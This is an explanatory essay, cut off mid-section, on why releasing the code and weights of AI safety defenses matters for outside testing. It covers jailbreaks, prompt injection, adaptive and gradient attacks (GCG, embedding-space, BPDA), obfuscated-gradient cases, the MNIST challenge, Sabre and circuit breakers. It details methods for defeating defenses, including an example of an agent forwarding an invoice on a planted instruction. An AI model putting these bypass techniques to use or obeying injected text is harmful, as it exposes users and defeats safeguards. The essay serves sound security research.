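# Releasing the Code and Weights of AI Defenses for Outside Attack Testing

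## What a released defense consists of and what outsiders can test with it

Developers train AI chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and build further safeguards around the trained model. People keep finding ways past both. Researchers and companies have responded with many defenses, which are training methods, filters, prompts and separate models meant to stop people from making an AI system misbehave. The developer of a defense normally reports how well it worked in the developer's own tests. Some developers also publish the code or the weights, which are the stored numbers that make up a trained model (a checkpoint is one saved copy of them). Outsiders can then attack the defense on their own machines and check the reported figures. Other developers withhold the code, the weights or both, so outsiders have only a paper or a website to examine.

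### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the defenses against them

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards to get something it would refuse to write, for instance by asking for a phishing email as part of a story whose hero has to write one. In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, an assistant asked to summarize an inbox opens a message with a planted line about forwarding the latest invoice to an outside address, and forwards it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses, including some against each kind of attack. They note that jailbreaks usually aim at content that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users through stolen data, deleted files or unauthorized emails.

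The simplest defense is a prompt, meaning extra text that the developer adds to the model's input. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on that task. Other defenses change the model's weights through training. StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, trains a model on generated examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore instructions hidden in data. A safeguard classifier leaves the main model unchanged and screens its inputs or outputs. PromptGuard, for example, is a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. When such a classifier flags a text, the user gets a standard refusal. A developer can also write a fixed rule in code, such as a check that blocks any reply containing a stored password.

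### Attack success rates and threat models

Developers usually state their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful tasks on which an attack succeeds. They also need to report what judges success (a person, a keyword check or another model) and how many tries the attack gets per task. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of tries matters. If an attack works with probability *p* on one try, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that chance is 98%.

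Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a real comparison. The developers of one jailbreak method sampled 392 responses per harmful request, picked the most promising one and reported an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for a rival method that got a single response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the chat model Llama 2 7B. Sampling each request 50 times with randomness set high gave an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, under a similar judge. Judges also distort the ASR. In one of the team's worked examples, two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured ASRs average 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system.

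An ASR also presupposes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, has access to and wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written with image classifiers in mind, argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives a threat model for a language model with a detector attached. The attacker wants to get unsafe answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while evading the detector. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the detector's internal thresholds, but cannot alter the weights or the data the defender used to calibrate the detector. Someone who got unsafe answers by retraining the model would learn something useful about it but would not refute the defense, because retraining is outside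 the threat model. Carlini and colleagues say the same of any attack outside a defense's threat model.

### Why a defense can score near zero and still fail

In a hypothetical case, a company puts a safeguard classifier in front of an assistant that reads email. It tests the classifier on 200 injection emails collected from past incidents, each with its own harmful goal. Two get past the classifier and achieve their goals, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 1%. Nearly all the emails give the assistant a direct order, which the classifier has learned to recognize.

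A tester now pursues the same 200 goals, but after each failure she reads the classifier's verdict and rewrites the email. After a dozen attempts, she notices that emails written as routine announcements about company procedure pass. She rewrites the injections in that style, makes up to 20 tries per goal, and achieves 184 of the 200, an ASR of 92%. Resending the same emails would not have raised the ASR, because this classifier always returns the same verdict for the same email. Her attack is adaptive, meaning that she tuned it against one particular defense.

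Measured gaps can be as wide as the one in the invented example. Nasr and colleagues tested prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks while exposed to instructions planted to divert it. The benchmark's fixed attacks had ASRs as low as 1%, but an adaptive search raised the ASR above 95%.

How long a tester keeps attacking also affects the result. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had a second model try to extract them in rounds of ten attacks. After 25 rounds, every defense that relied on the model itself had leaked a little, but none had failed completely. In longer runs, a screen on the inputs failed at round 39, and security rules placed at both ends of the prompt failed at round 277. The attacker got almost nothing for many rounds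 and then nearly everything in one, so a tester who stopped early would have made the defense look stronger than it was.

A fixed rule that blocked replies quoting the hidden instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. That result deserves less weight than it seems to, because the scoring counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared in the reply letter for letter, which is also what the rule checked for. Both would have missed a secret spelled backward. Most of the team also works for Swept AI, whose testing product the paper recommends.

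### Access, gradients and the search for attacks

A white-box tester has the weights and can run any computation on them, while a black-box tester can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box testers who also see the model's probabilities for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from those who see only the finished text.

White-box testers can compute gradients. A language model turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and calculates from these vectors how probable any given continuation is. The attacker picks a continuation that would signal success, such as an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help, and defines a loss that falls as this continuation becomes more likely:

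*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(target | *x*)

The gradient of *L* gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each number in the input vectors changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. A black-box tester who sees probabilities can estimate some of the same information by changing the input slightly and querying again many times. For this reason, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. A tester who sees only the finished text knows even less, because a refusal that was nearly an acceptance can read like any other refusal.

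Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can slightly darken a pixel. The attacker can still use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. If *g* is the gradient at one position, replacing a token with vector *e* by one with vector *e′* should change the loss by about (*e′* − *e*) · *g*, so the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary without running the model on each candidate. This estimate is only good for small changes, and a new word is a large one, so the attacker still has to run the model on the top candidates. The best-known attack of this type, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimize a string of 20 tokens, or 256,000 queries in all. Only someone with the weights can run an embedding-space attack, which alters the vectors directly without requiring them to match real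 words.

GCG is one form of a loop that Nasr and colleagues find behind most adaptive attacks:

1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by how close it brings the model to the harmful outcome.
3. Select the best.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that produces them, and start again.

In GCG, gradients guide the proposals. In the team's own search attack, a language model reads earlier attempts with their scores and writes eight new ones, while another model grades the target's reactions from 1 to 10. These grades give partial credit, which separates refusals that would otherwise look alike. In a reinforcement-learning attack, the update step changes the weights of the attacking model itself. A human attacker goes through the same four steps. The score is always a stand-in for real success, so a search can raise it without getting closer to breaking the defense. Against StruQ,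 one automated attacker raised its score by repeating the target phrase over and over, which proved nothing about the defense. This is one reason the team checked its successful attacks by hand.

The team's experience suggests that weights are valuable to testers for much more than their gradients. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and used one against only one of the twelve defenses. Several of their other attacks used numbers that a finished reply does not contain, such as a detector's confidence or the probability that the defended model gave to a harmful answer. A tester running a copy of the defense has unrestricted access to those numbers. Casper and colleagues also favor white-box testing because gradient methods find strings that look like gibberish to people and that a search through natural language would be very unlikely to find.

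Black-box testers can also try a transfer attack, which they develop on a model whose weights are public and then use on the closed one. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from transfer. A more recent survey, *SoK* (2026), lists an improved version of GCG with limited transfer to stronger closed models. Transfer attacks are easy to try, but a failed one is weak evidence that the closed model is safe.

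### What a developer can make available

The parts of a defense can come out separately, and each part opens different tests.

| What the developer makes available | What outsiders can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The reasoning; a copy that testers build from the description | The developer's own version and its reported figures |
| Code | Programming errors; the calculation of the ASR, if the code includes it; for a prompt or a fixed rule, the whole defense on any model the testers can run | For a trained defense, the trained model itself, unless testers can pay to train it again |
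| Weights | Gradient and embedding-space attacks; the model's internal activity; further training (fine-tuning); unlimited tries on an unchanging checkpoint | The source of a weakness in the training data; any filter or prompt that exists only in the finished product |
| Training data and recipe | Overlap between training attacks and test attacks; kinds of attack that the training left out; retraining with one ingredient removed | Attacks on the exact checkpoint, if the developer keeps the weights |
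| Application without source | Repeated runs on the tester's own machine with inputs of the tester's choice | The method's code; gradients, unless someone takes the program apart |
| Hosted interface | Attacks by hand, by gradient-free search and by transfer, against the complete product | Gradients, internal activity and unrestricted fine-tuning; each safeguard on its own; tries beyond the usage limit; an exact repeat once the developer changes the system |

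How useful the code alone is depends on the kind of defense. Prompt sandwiching is a few lines of text, so the code contains the whole defense. For a trained defense, the code is closer to instructions for making one. If a tester follows them and breaks the resulting defense, the developer can still answer that the original was better, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues ask for the trained model as well as the source code. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that released code often omitted the calculation of the attack success rate (ASR).

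Weights are most informative when testers get them both with and without the defense. *Position* (2025), on outside evaluation of proprietary systems, recommends giving testers a version of the model with its safeguards and a version without them, so that they can measure what the safeguards add. If an attack succeeds on 20% of tasks with a defense and on 22% without it, the 20% rate is little evidence that the defense works. Having the weights also means that some attacks take very little compute. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used no gradient-based search. They removed the internal signal associated with refusing, or wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, and attack success rates on safeguarded public models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

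A hosted interface, unlike a checkpoint, lets testers attack the system that people actually use, with every filter in place. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a minimum for audits partly for this reason. But outsiders can't tell which component stopped an attack, because a model that refuses reliably and a weak model behind a strict filter can produce the same refusals.

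Developers can also give selected testers deeper access without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run white-box procedures on the developer's servers without obtaining a copy of the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three levels, from black-box queries with minimal information to full white-box access with comprehensive information, and places the top level beyond the current state of the art. The paper is about model capabilities, but its levels suit tests of defenses equally well. The limitation of this approach is that the developer chooses the testers.

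### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, which gave cryptographers an answer to how much a designer should assume an attacker knows. One requirement, as translated in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Only the key has to stay secret, and users must be able to change it easily. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "the enemy knows the system".

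Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and if an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector.

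Attacks on the defense MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing a defense's design. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again, on the assumption that a planted instruction caused them. It relies on the attacker not knowing about the dummy task. Nasr and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 76% with a search that used no information about the defense, and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the implementation.

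In this scheme, weights are neither quite the design nor quite the key. They would make a poor key, so a defense that is safe only while its weights stay secret is fragile. Training a replacement takes far more work than generating a new password, and because attacks often transfer between models, the replacement might well share the old weakness. Queries can also leak some information. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who see a model's probabilities may be able to work out parts of its architecture.

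A developer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep a defense's weights private, by running white-box attacks in-house or inviting outsiders to run them. Kerckhoffs wanted an army to survive the theft of its cipher system, which is different from handing the system out. Having the weights also lets an attacker do things that knowing the design does not: make unlimited attempts with no account to lose, compute gradients at every step, and edit the model until the defense is gone. Allowing this carries little risk for a research model that nobody deploys. The risk is higher for a classifier that guards a product in daily use, because attackers could practice on an exact copy before attacking the real one.

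## Image-classifier defenses and the origin of the release rule

The expectation that developers publish their defenses began in research on image classifiers, several years before chat models became a common target. The attacker alters an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The attacker may usually change each pixel by at most ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Papers mostly report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Two common test sets are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs in ten classes.

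In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and none withstood a white-box attack. They first had to rebuild seven of the methods, because the developers had not released code and did not provide it when contacted. Carlini and Wagner advise developers to release source code, arguing that withholding it hinders later security analysis.

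### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defenses held up against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a flaw that makes gradient attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each developer had set for the attacker.

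The standard white-box attack on a classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on the correct label, moves every pixel by a fixed amount *α* in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from the original:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)))

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. If *g* is the rounding and *f* the classifier, the chain rule gives the gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) as *f*′(*g*(*x*)) · *g*′(*x*). Rounding is a step function, so *g*′ is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. PGD then has no direction to move in and returns the image it started from, even though images that fool the classifier still exist.

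Athalye and his coauthors got around such steps with a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forward, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if *g*′ were 1. This is wrong in detail but good enough over many steps, because a rounded image looks much like the original. The paper describes three types of obfuscated gradient, each with its own cause:

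| Type | Cause | Example, with the developers' robust accuracy | Way around it | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding has a gradient that is zero, missing or wrong | Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, combined with adversarial training: 80% | BPDA | 30% |
| Stochastic | The defense makes random changes on every run, so a gradient from one run misleads | Random resizing and padding of the image: 32.8% | Averaging the gradient over many random draws | 0% |
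| Vanishing or exploding | The defense passes the image through a network many times, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without bound | PixelDefend, which moves the image toward a more typical one before classifying it: 46% | BPDA | 9% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone keeps at the same ε. The developers of the random-resizing defense had considered attacking over more random draws but dismissed the idea as computationally impossible.

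A results table in a paper may not show whether a classifier resists attack or just has a useless gradient, because both kinds can score 80%. One warning sign is an attack that does worse with many steps than with a single step, and another is a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one. The published results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign, since the white-box attack left 80% accuracy while images transferred from another model left 67%. But readers can only notice these signs if the developers ran the relevant tests and published the results. A tester with a running copy can raise ε until every attack ought to succeed, inspect the gradient at each stage of the defense, and replace any suspicious stage with BPDA.

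The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. Complete code was public for four of the nine defenses. Three of those four had obfuscated gradients, so the release of code did not indicate that a defense was sound. Released code did save testers much work. Rebuilding the ICLR defenses took five times as long as evaluating them, according to a footnote in the guide that Carlini and colleagues published a year later.

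### What the 2019 guide asks for

The 2018 paper had already called source code plus a trained model "perhaps the most useful method of making testable claims." The guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, made releasing both a checklist item. Its writers included Carlini and Athalye, who had broken many defenses; Aleksander Mądry, who led work on the adversarial training that survived their attacks; and Ian Goodfellow, who had helped develop the thermometer encoding defense.

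Carlini and colleagues ask for the full source code because outsiders are much more likely to analyze a defense they don't have to build first, and because a conference paper of about eight pages rarely has room for every detail. They regard the code as the definitive reference for the defense.

They also want the trained model, partly because some researchers can't afford to train their own. It should be the model that produced the paper's results, because testing a different one can't show whether the published figures were right.

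Their third request is a script that runs the whole defense on a given input with a single command. Developers tend to write code for fast full evaluations, which may be hard for a newcomer to follow. An outsider first needs code that is correct, even if it is slow, mainly to confirm that the defense is running as intended. The checklist adds an installation guide that lists all of the code's software dependencies.

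The guide lists release under "common severe flaws", alongside errors such as failing to try an adaptive attack. This is a little odd, since a developer can run a flawless evaluation and publish only the paper. The better argument for release is that even careful evaluations can contain subtle mistakes, which outsiders might find if they have the code. The guide also points researchers to community websites, including RobustML, which lists only white-box defenses with open code. Each entry gives the developers' claim and threat model, with a column for outside analyses whose code is also open.

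### The MNIST challenge

Mądry's group had released a defense in stages two years before the guide. In Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the group describes adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the permitted change *δ* that most raises the loss on image *x* with label *y*. The outer problem is training, which adjusts the weights *θ* to keep that worst loss low. The group used PGD for the inner search. Its MNIST network, trained with ε at 0.3, had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images, 95.4% under the strongest black-box attack the group tried, and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack.

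Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the loss always ended at about the same value. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Testing this properly required other people's attacks, so they invited researchers to try.

The challenge page, *mnist challenge* (2017), records what was public at each stage. From the start, anyone could download the training code, the network's architecture and two trained practice networks, one of them adversarially trained. The group withheld the weights of the network under test and the random seed used to train it, but published a SHA-256 digest of the secret file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the weights came out, anyone could use the digest to check that they belonged to the network the contestants had attacked.

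Contestants emailed altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images. The group ran them through the secret network and sent back its prediction for each. The first leaderboard entries date from late June 2017, and this black-box phase closed on October 15. The best entry used a second neural network to generate the altered images and lowered the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%. An attack that Florian Tramèr had developed on three separately trained copies of the network came second, at 93.54%. Both lowered accuracy further than the group's own black-box attacks had on the similar network in its paper.

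The group released the weights on October 19, four days after the black-box phase closed, and opened a white-box leaderboard on November 6. It seeded the board with standard attacks, one of which, PGD with 50 random restarts, cut accuracy to 89.62%. An off-the-shelf attack with the weights therefore caused 1,038 errors on the first day, compared with 724 for the best black-box entry after more than three months of competition. The transfer attacks had been especially misleading. Images made by running PGD on the public adversarially trained network had left the secret network's accuracy at 97.79%, close to its accuracy with no attack.

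After that, progress nearly stopped. The best white-box result on the page, from August 2021, is 88.00%, and the group stopped taking submissions in May 2022. Almost four years of attempts, including attacks designed for the purpose, lowered the figure by only 1.62 percentage points. This is far better evidence for the defense than anything in the original paper, because the later attackers had the exact network and a strong incentive to beat the previous entry.

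The evidence covers only the contest's threat model, in which no pixel changes by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, relaxed that limit, so their attacks do not refute the group's claim. Schott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, reported that the defense was highly susceptible to changes measured by total squared distance (L2) or by the number of altered pixels (L0). Their L2 result contradicted the earlier finding by Mądry's group that accuracy remained quite good under large L2 changes.

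Schott and colleagues also found the defense not much better than rounding every pixel to black or white. MNIST digits are already nearly black and white. If an attacker lightens a black pixel by 0.3, rounding turns it black again, so rounding alone provides much of the protection against this kind of attack. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defense will work on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the group's own figure was 45.8%.

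### Sabre

Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, filters noise out of an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted it for 2024. Diallo and Patras reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at an ε of 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) raised that success rate to 100% by changing one line of the released code.

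The paper alone gave grounds for suspicion. It reported about 92.66% accuracy at an ε of 0.5, a limit that lets an attacker turn every image the same plain gray, so that no classifier could do better than guess. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist from the 2019 guide and an image of the paper, and the model identified both problems. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which could explain the higher accuracy under attack. They accepted that an attacker could in theory turn every image gray, but said that an attack method might not find such changes. This nearly concedes the point, because one method's failure to find the images that defeat a defense does not make the defense robust.

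The code showed why the attacks had failed. The paper described Sabre as end-to-end differentiable, so PGD should have been able to use its true gradient. But the evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA, a method designed for defenses with no usable gradient, which replaced the true gradient with a worse one. When Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the developers' own evaluation on MNIST, accuracy fell below 5%. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0%. The same correction also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

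Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and released a second version, which rounded the pixels first. They said that Sabre had always included this step and that they had left it out of the paper as unimportant. Their rounding function was meant to have a usable gradient, but a bug made the slope negative almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from adversarial images. This time Carlini added a BPDA wrapper, and the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was again 100%. On MNIST, where the new step turned every pixel black or white, the ASR was 21%, compared with 13% in a 2017 paper that used such rounding alone. The comparison is loose because the figures come from separate papers. When Carlini made the rounding less coarse, the ASR on MNIST also rose to 100%.

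The developers could not supply a trained model, so Carlini trained his own CIFAR-10 network with their code. They replied that the fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10 and that his model needed a different adjustment. Without the original weights, he could not settle the matter.

In late May 2024, the developers released a third version together with a trained CIFAR-10 model. About 300 lines of code had changed, but only one mattered for the attack. It rounded the inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero and the robust accuracy appear to be 90%. Carlini switched that line off while searching for adversarial examples and switched it back on for the final measurement. Accuracy on the developers' model was 0%. He had the result on the day they finished the release.

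A fourth version, in June, removed all the rounding. The developers said this was the code behind the paper, although they had earlier called rounding a necessary part of the defense. When Carlini ran it unchanged, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, while the paper reported 93%. Since stepping along the gradient was helping the classifier, he put a minus sign in front of *α* to step the other way, and accuracy dropped to 4%. He offers no firm explanation of why the gradient pointed backward. He sent the developers the altered images, but they did not agree to check them, so he is the only source for the 4% result.

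The dispute lasted through four versions partly because nobody outside the project could tell which code and weights had produced the published numbers. Publishing a digest with the paper, like the one for the MNIST challenge, would have identified the original files. The released code still let Carlini break each version with a one-line change. The conference's reviewers had accepted the paper despite its impossible figures.

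### How far developers follow the rule

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. The developers of all thirteen had published their code or supplied it on request. By 2020, developers tested nearly all defenses against adaptive attacks, up from close to zero in 2017 and a third in 2018. Even so, the team got around all thirteen and substantially lowered their accuracy. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without redesigning it for their own defense. Tramèr and colleagues read the source code for ideas about where each defense might fail, then shared their findings with the developers. All but one group accepted that the attacks worked, and the remaining group never replied.

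More recent figures come from research on backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers, for example with a small pattern in an image. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 80% provided source code, but only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Many developers therefore let others inspect their defenses without having tried an informed attack themselves.

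The 80% figure probably overstates compliance with the 2019 guide, because it covers source code and not the trained model or a script that runs the defense. It also describes only papers at selective conferences and may not hold for the rest of the field. The reviewers recommend that every paper on a backdoor defense or attack come with code. In their own experiments they re-ran only defenses with public code that worked, so a developer who released nothing could not do badly. Working public code also matters to researchers who set AI agents to attack published image defenses.

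## Circuit breakers and the embedding-space attacks on their public weights

In June 2024, a team from Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety proposed circuit breakers, a defense against jailbreaks. Their paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024), reported low attack success rates (ASRs) on two defended chat models, even when attackers had the weights. Gray Swan published the code and both models in July. That same month, two outside researchers raised the ASR of one of the team's own white-box attacks from 9.6% to 100% on one model and from 15.7% to 100% on the other. Part of the increase came from a better attack and part from more generous counting of successes.

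### How representation rerouting works

As a language model reads or writes text, each of its layers computes a vector for every token. These vectors, called the model's internal states or representations, reflect what the text is about and what is likely to follow. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still enter the states that accompany a harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal also gets the answer. Zou and colleagues tried to make those states useless. They reasoned that every attack, however it is worded, has to bring the model into such a state before the model can write anything harmful, so a defense at that point would not have to anticipate particular attacks. Three members of the team had helped develop the GCG attack a year earlier.

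Zou and colleagues' main method, representation rerouting (RR), uses two sets of training text. For the circuit breaker set, they had an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers. They then removed examples that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, because they planned to test on it. The retain set contains text that the model should keep handling as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

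One of the two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, needed changes to its training data because it already refused most harmful requests. Reading a harmful request before a harmful answer could put the model into a refusing state, and training would then disrupt that state instead of the one that produces harmful answers. The team therefore added examples that contained only the harmful answer, which lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. The team also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not weaken the model's existing tendency to refuse.

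Training starts with two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen and the other learns, and both read the same text. For a harmful text *x*ₛ, the rerouting loss compares the direction of their internal states:

*L*ₛ = ReLU(cos(rep_frozen(*x*ₛ), rep_new(*x*ₛ)))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the frozen copy's state were the two-number vector (3, 4), a new state of (4, −3) would bring the loss to zero, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so pushing the new state past a right angle does not lower the loss further. Real states have thousands of numbers, so a great many directions are at right angles to the original, and the loss does not specify which one the new state should take.

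For a harmless text *x*ᵣ, the retain loss is the ordinary distance between the two states:

*L*ᵣ = ‖rep_frozen(*x*ᵣ) − rep_new(*x*ᵣ)‖₂

It reaches zero only if the two copies agree in both direction and length. The total loss adds the two with weights that change over training, where *t* is the current step and *T* the total number of steps:

*L* = *c*ₛ*L*ₛ + *c*ᵣ*L*ᵣ, with *c*ₛ = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c*ᵣ = *αt*/2*T*

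For Llama-3, the team set *α* to 10 and trained for 150 steps. The weight on rerouting starts near 10 and the weight on retention near 0. Halfway through, they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the last step both are 5. Early training therefore disrupts the harmful states with almost no penalty for damaging the rest of the model, and later training increasingly repairs that damage.

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) in the layers up to layer 20. Training took 20 minutes per model on one GPU. When an attack gets such a model to begin a harmful answer, the model typically starts producing meaningless words before it reveals anything. In some of the team's examples, the model's internal states had already been rerouted while it was still reading a harmful opening that the attacker had written for it.

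### What Gray Swan released and what the team had measured

Gray Swan put the weights of both defended models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They are based on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were already public, so testers could compare each model with and without the defense.

The team's published figures come from ten tests on HarmBench requests, nine with different attacks and one with no attack. The team used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers and verified its judgments by hand. The table gives the ASRs in percent for some of the tests, and the average over all ten.

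| Test | Mistral | Mistral + RR | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt after reading the replies) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Direct change to internal states | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
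| Average of all ten | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The prefilling results fit the theory behind the method best. Prefilling skips the refusal, which is why it worked so well on the undefended models, but it hardly worked on the defended ones. A Mistral model that other researchers had adversarially trained against GCG had a lower ASR than RR under GCG, at 7.8%, but its ASR was 46.9% under prefilling and 46.3% under the embedding-space attack.

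Zou and colleagues also tried the method on a model that reads images, where an attacker can run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the pixels. PGD got harmful answers to 91.0% of requests from the undefended model and 14.3% from the defended one. In a test of AI agents, they forced the model to begin its reply with a harmful function call, and the defense reduced the share of requests it complied with from 82% to 14%.

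The defense seemed to make the models only slightly less useful. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, dropped by less than 1% for both models. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, compared with 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus.

Zou and colleagues note that the embedding-space attack is an unrealistically strong threat model for language models. They still included it to represent the worst an attacker might do, and they counted resistance to it among the method's strengths. An outsider who improved this attack would therefore be testing a claim the developers had made.

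### The embedding-space attack

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, worked out the attack for models with public weights. The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and adds some extra vectors *e* after it, in the place where the vectors of further words would go. The attacker then minimizes the same loss as in GCG, with a chosen opening of the answer as the target:

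min over *e* of *L*(*e*), where *L*(*e*) = −log *p*(target | request, *e*)

Because the vectors need not belong to real tokens, the attacker can follow the gradient directly and adjust them all at once:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *η* · sign(∇*L*(*e*ₜ))

This is the PGD step that researchers use on images, except that it lowers the loss on a chosen answer and has no ε to limit how far the vectors may move. Schwinn and colleagues set the step size *η* to 0.001. Their attack averaged 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the model, compared with more than 22 minutes for GCG.

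An attacker can't type the resulting vectors into a chat window. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced each vector with that of the nearest real token, the attack stopped working. However, they also used the attack to make Llama 2 cooperative, and then asked it to write plain-language jailbreaks for requests not used in the attack. With 200 jailbreaks per request, they succeeded on 43.6% of the requests. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write any jailbreaks.

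### Three changes to the attack

Leo Schwinn, the first author of *Soft Prompt Threats*, and Simon Geisler reran the team's embedding-space attack on the released weights in July 2024. They made three changes and did not tune any settings.

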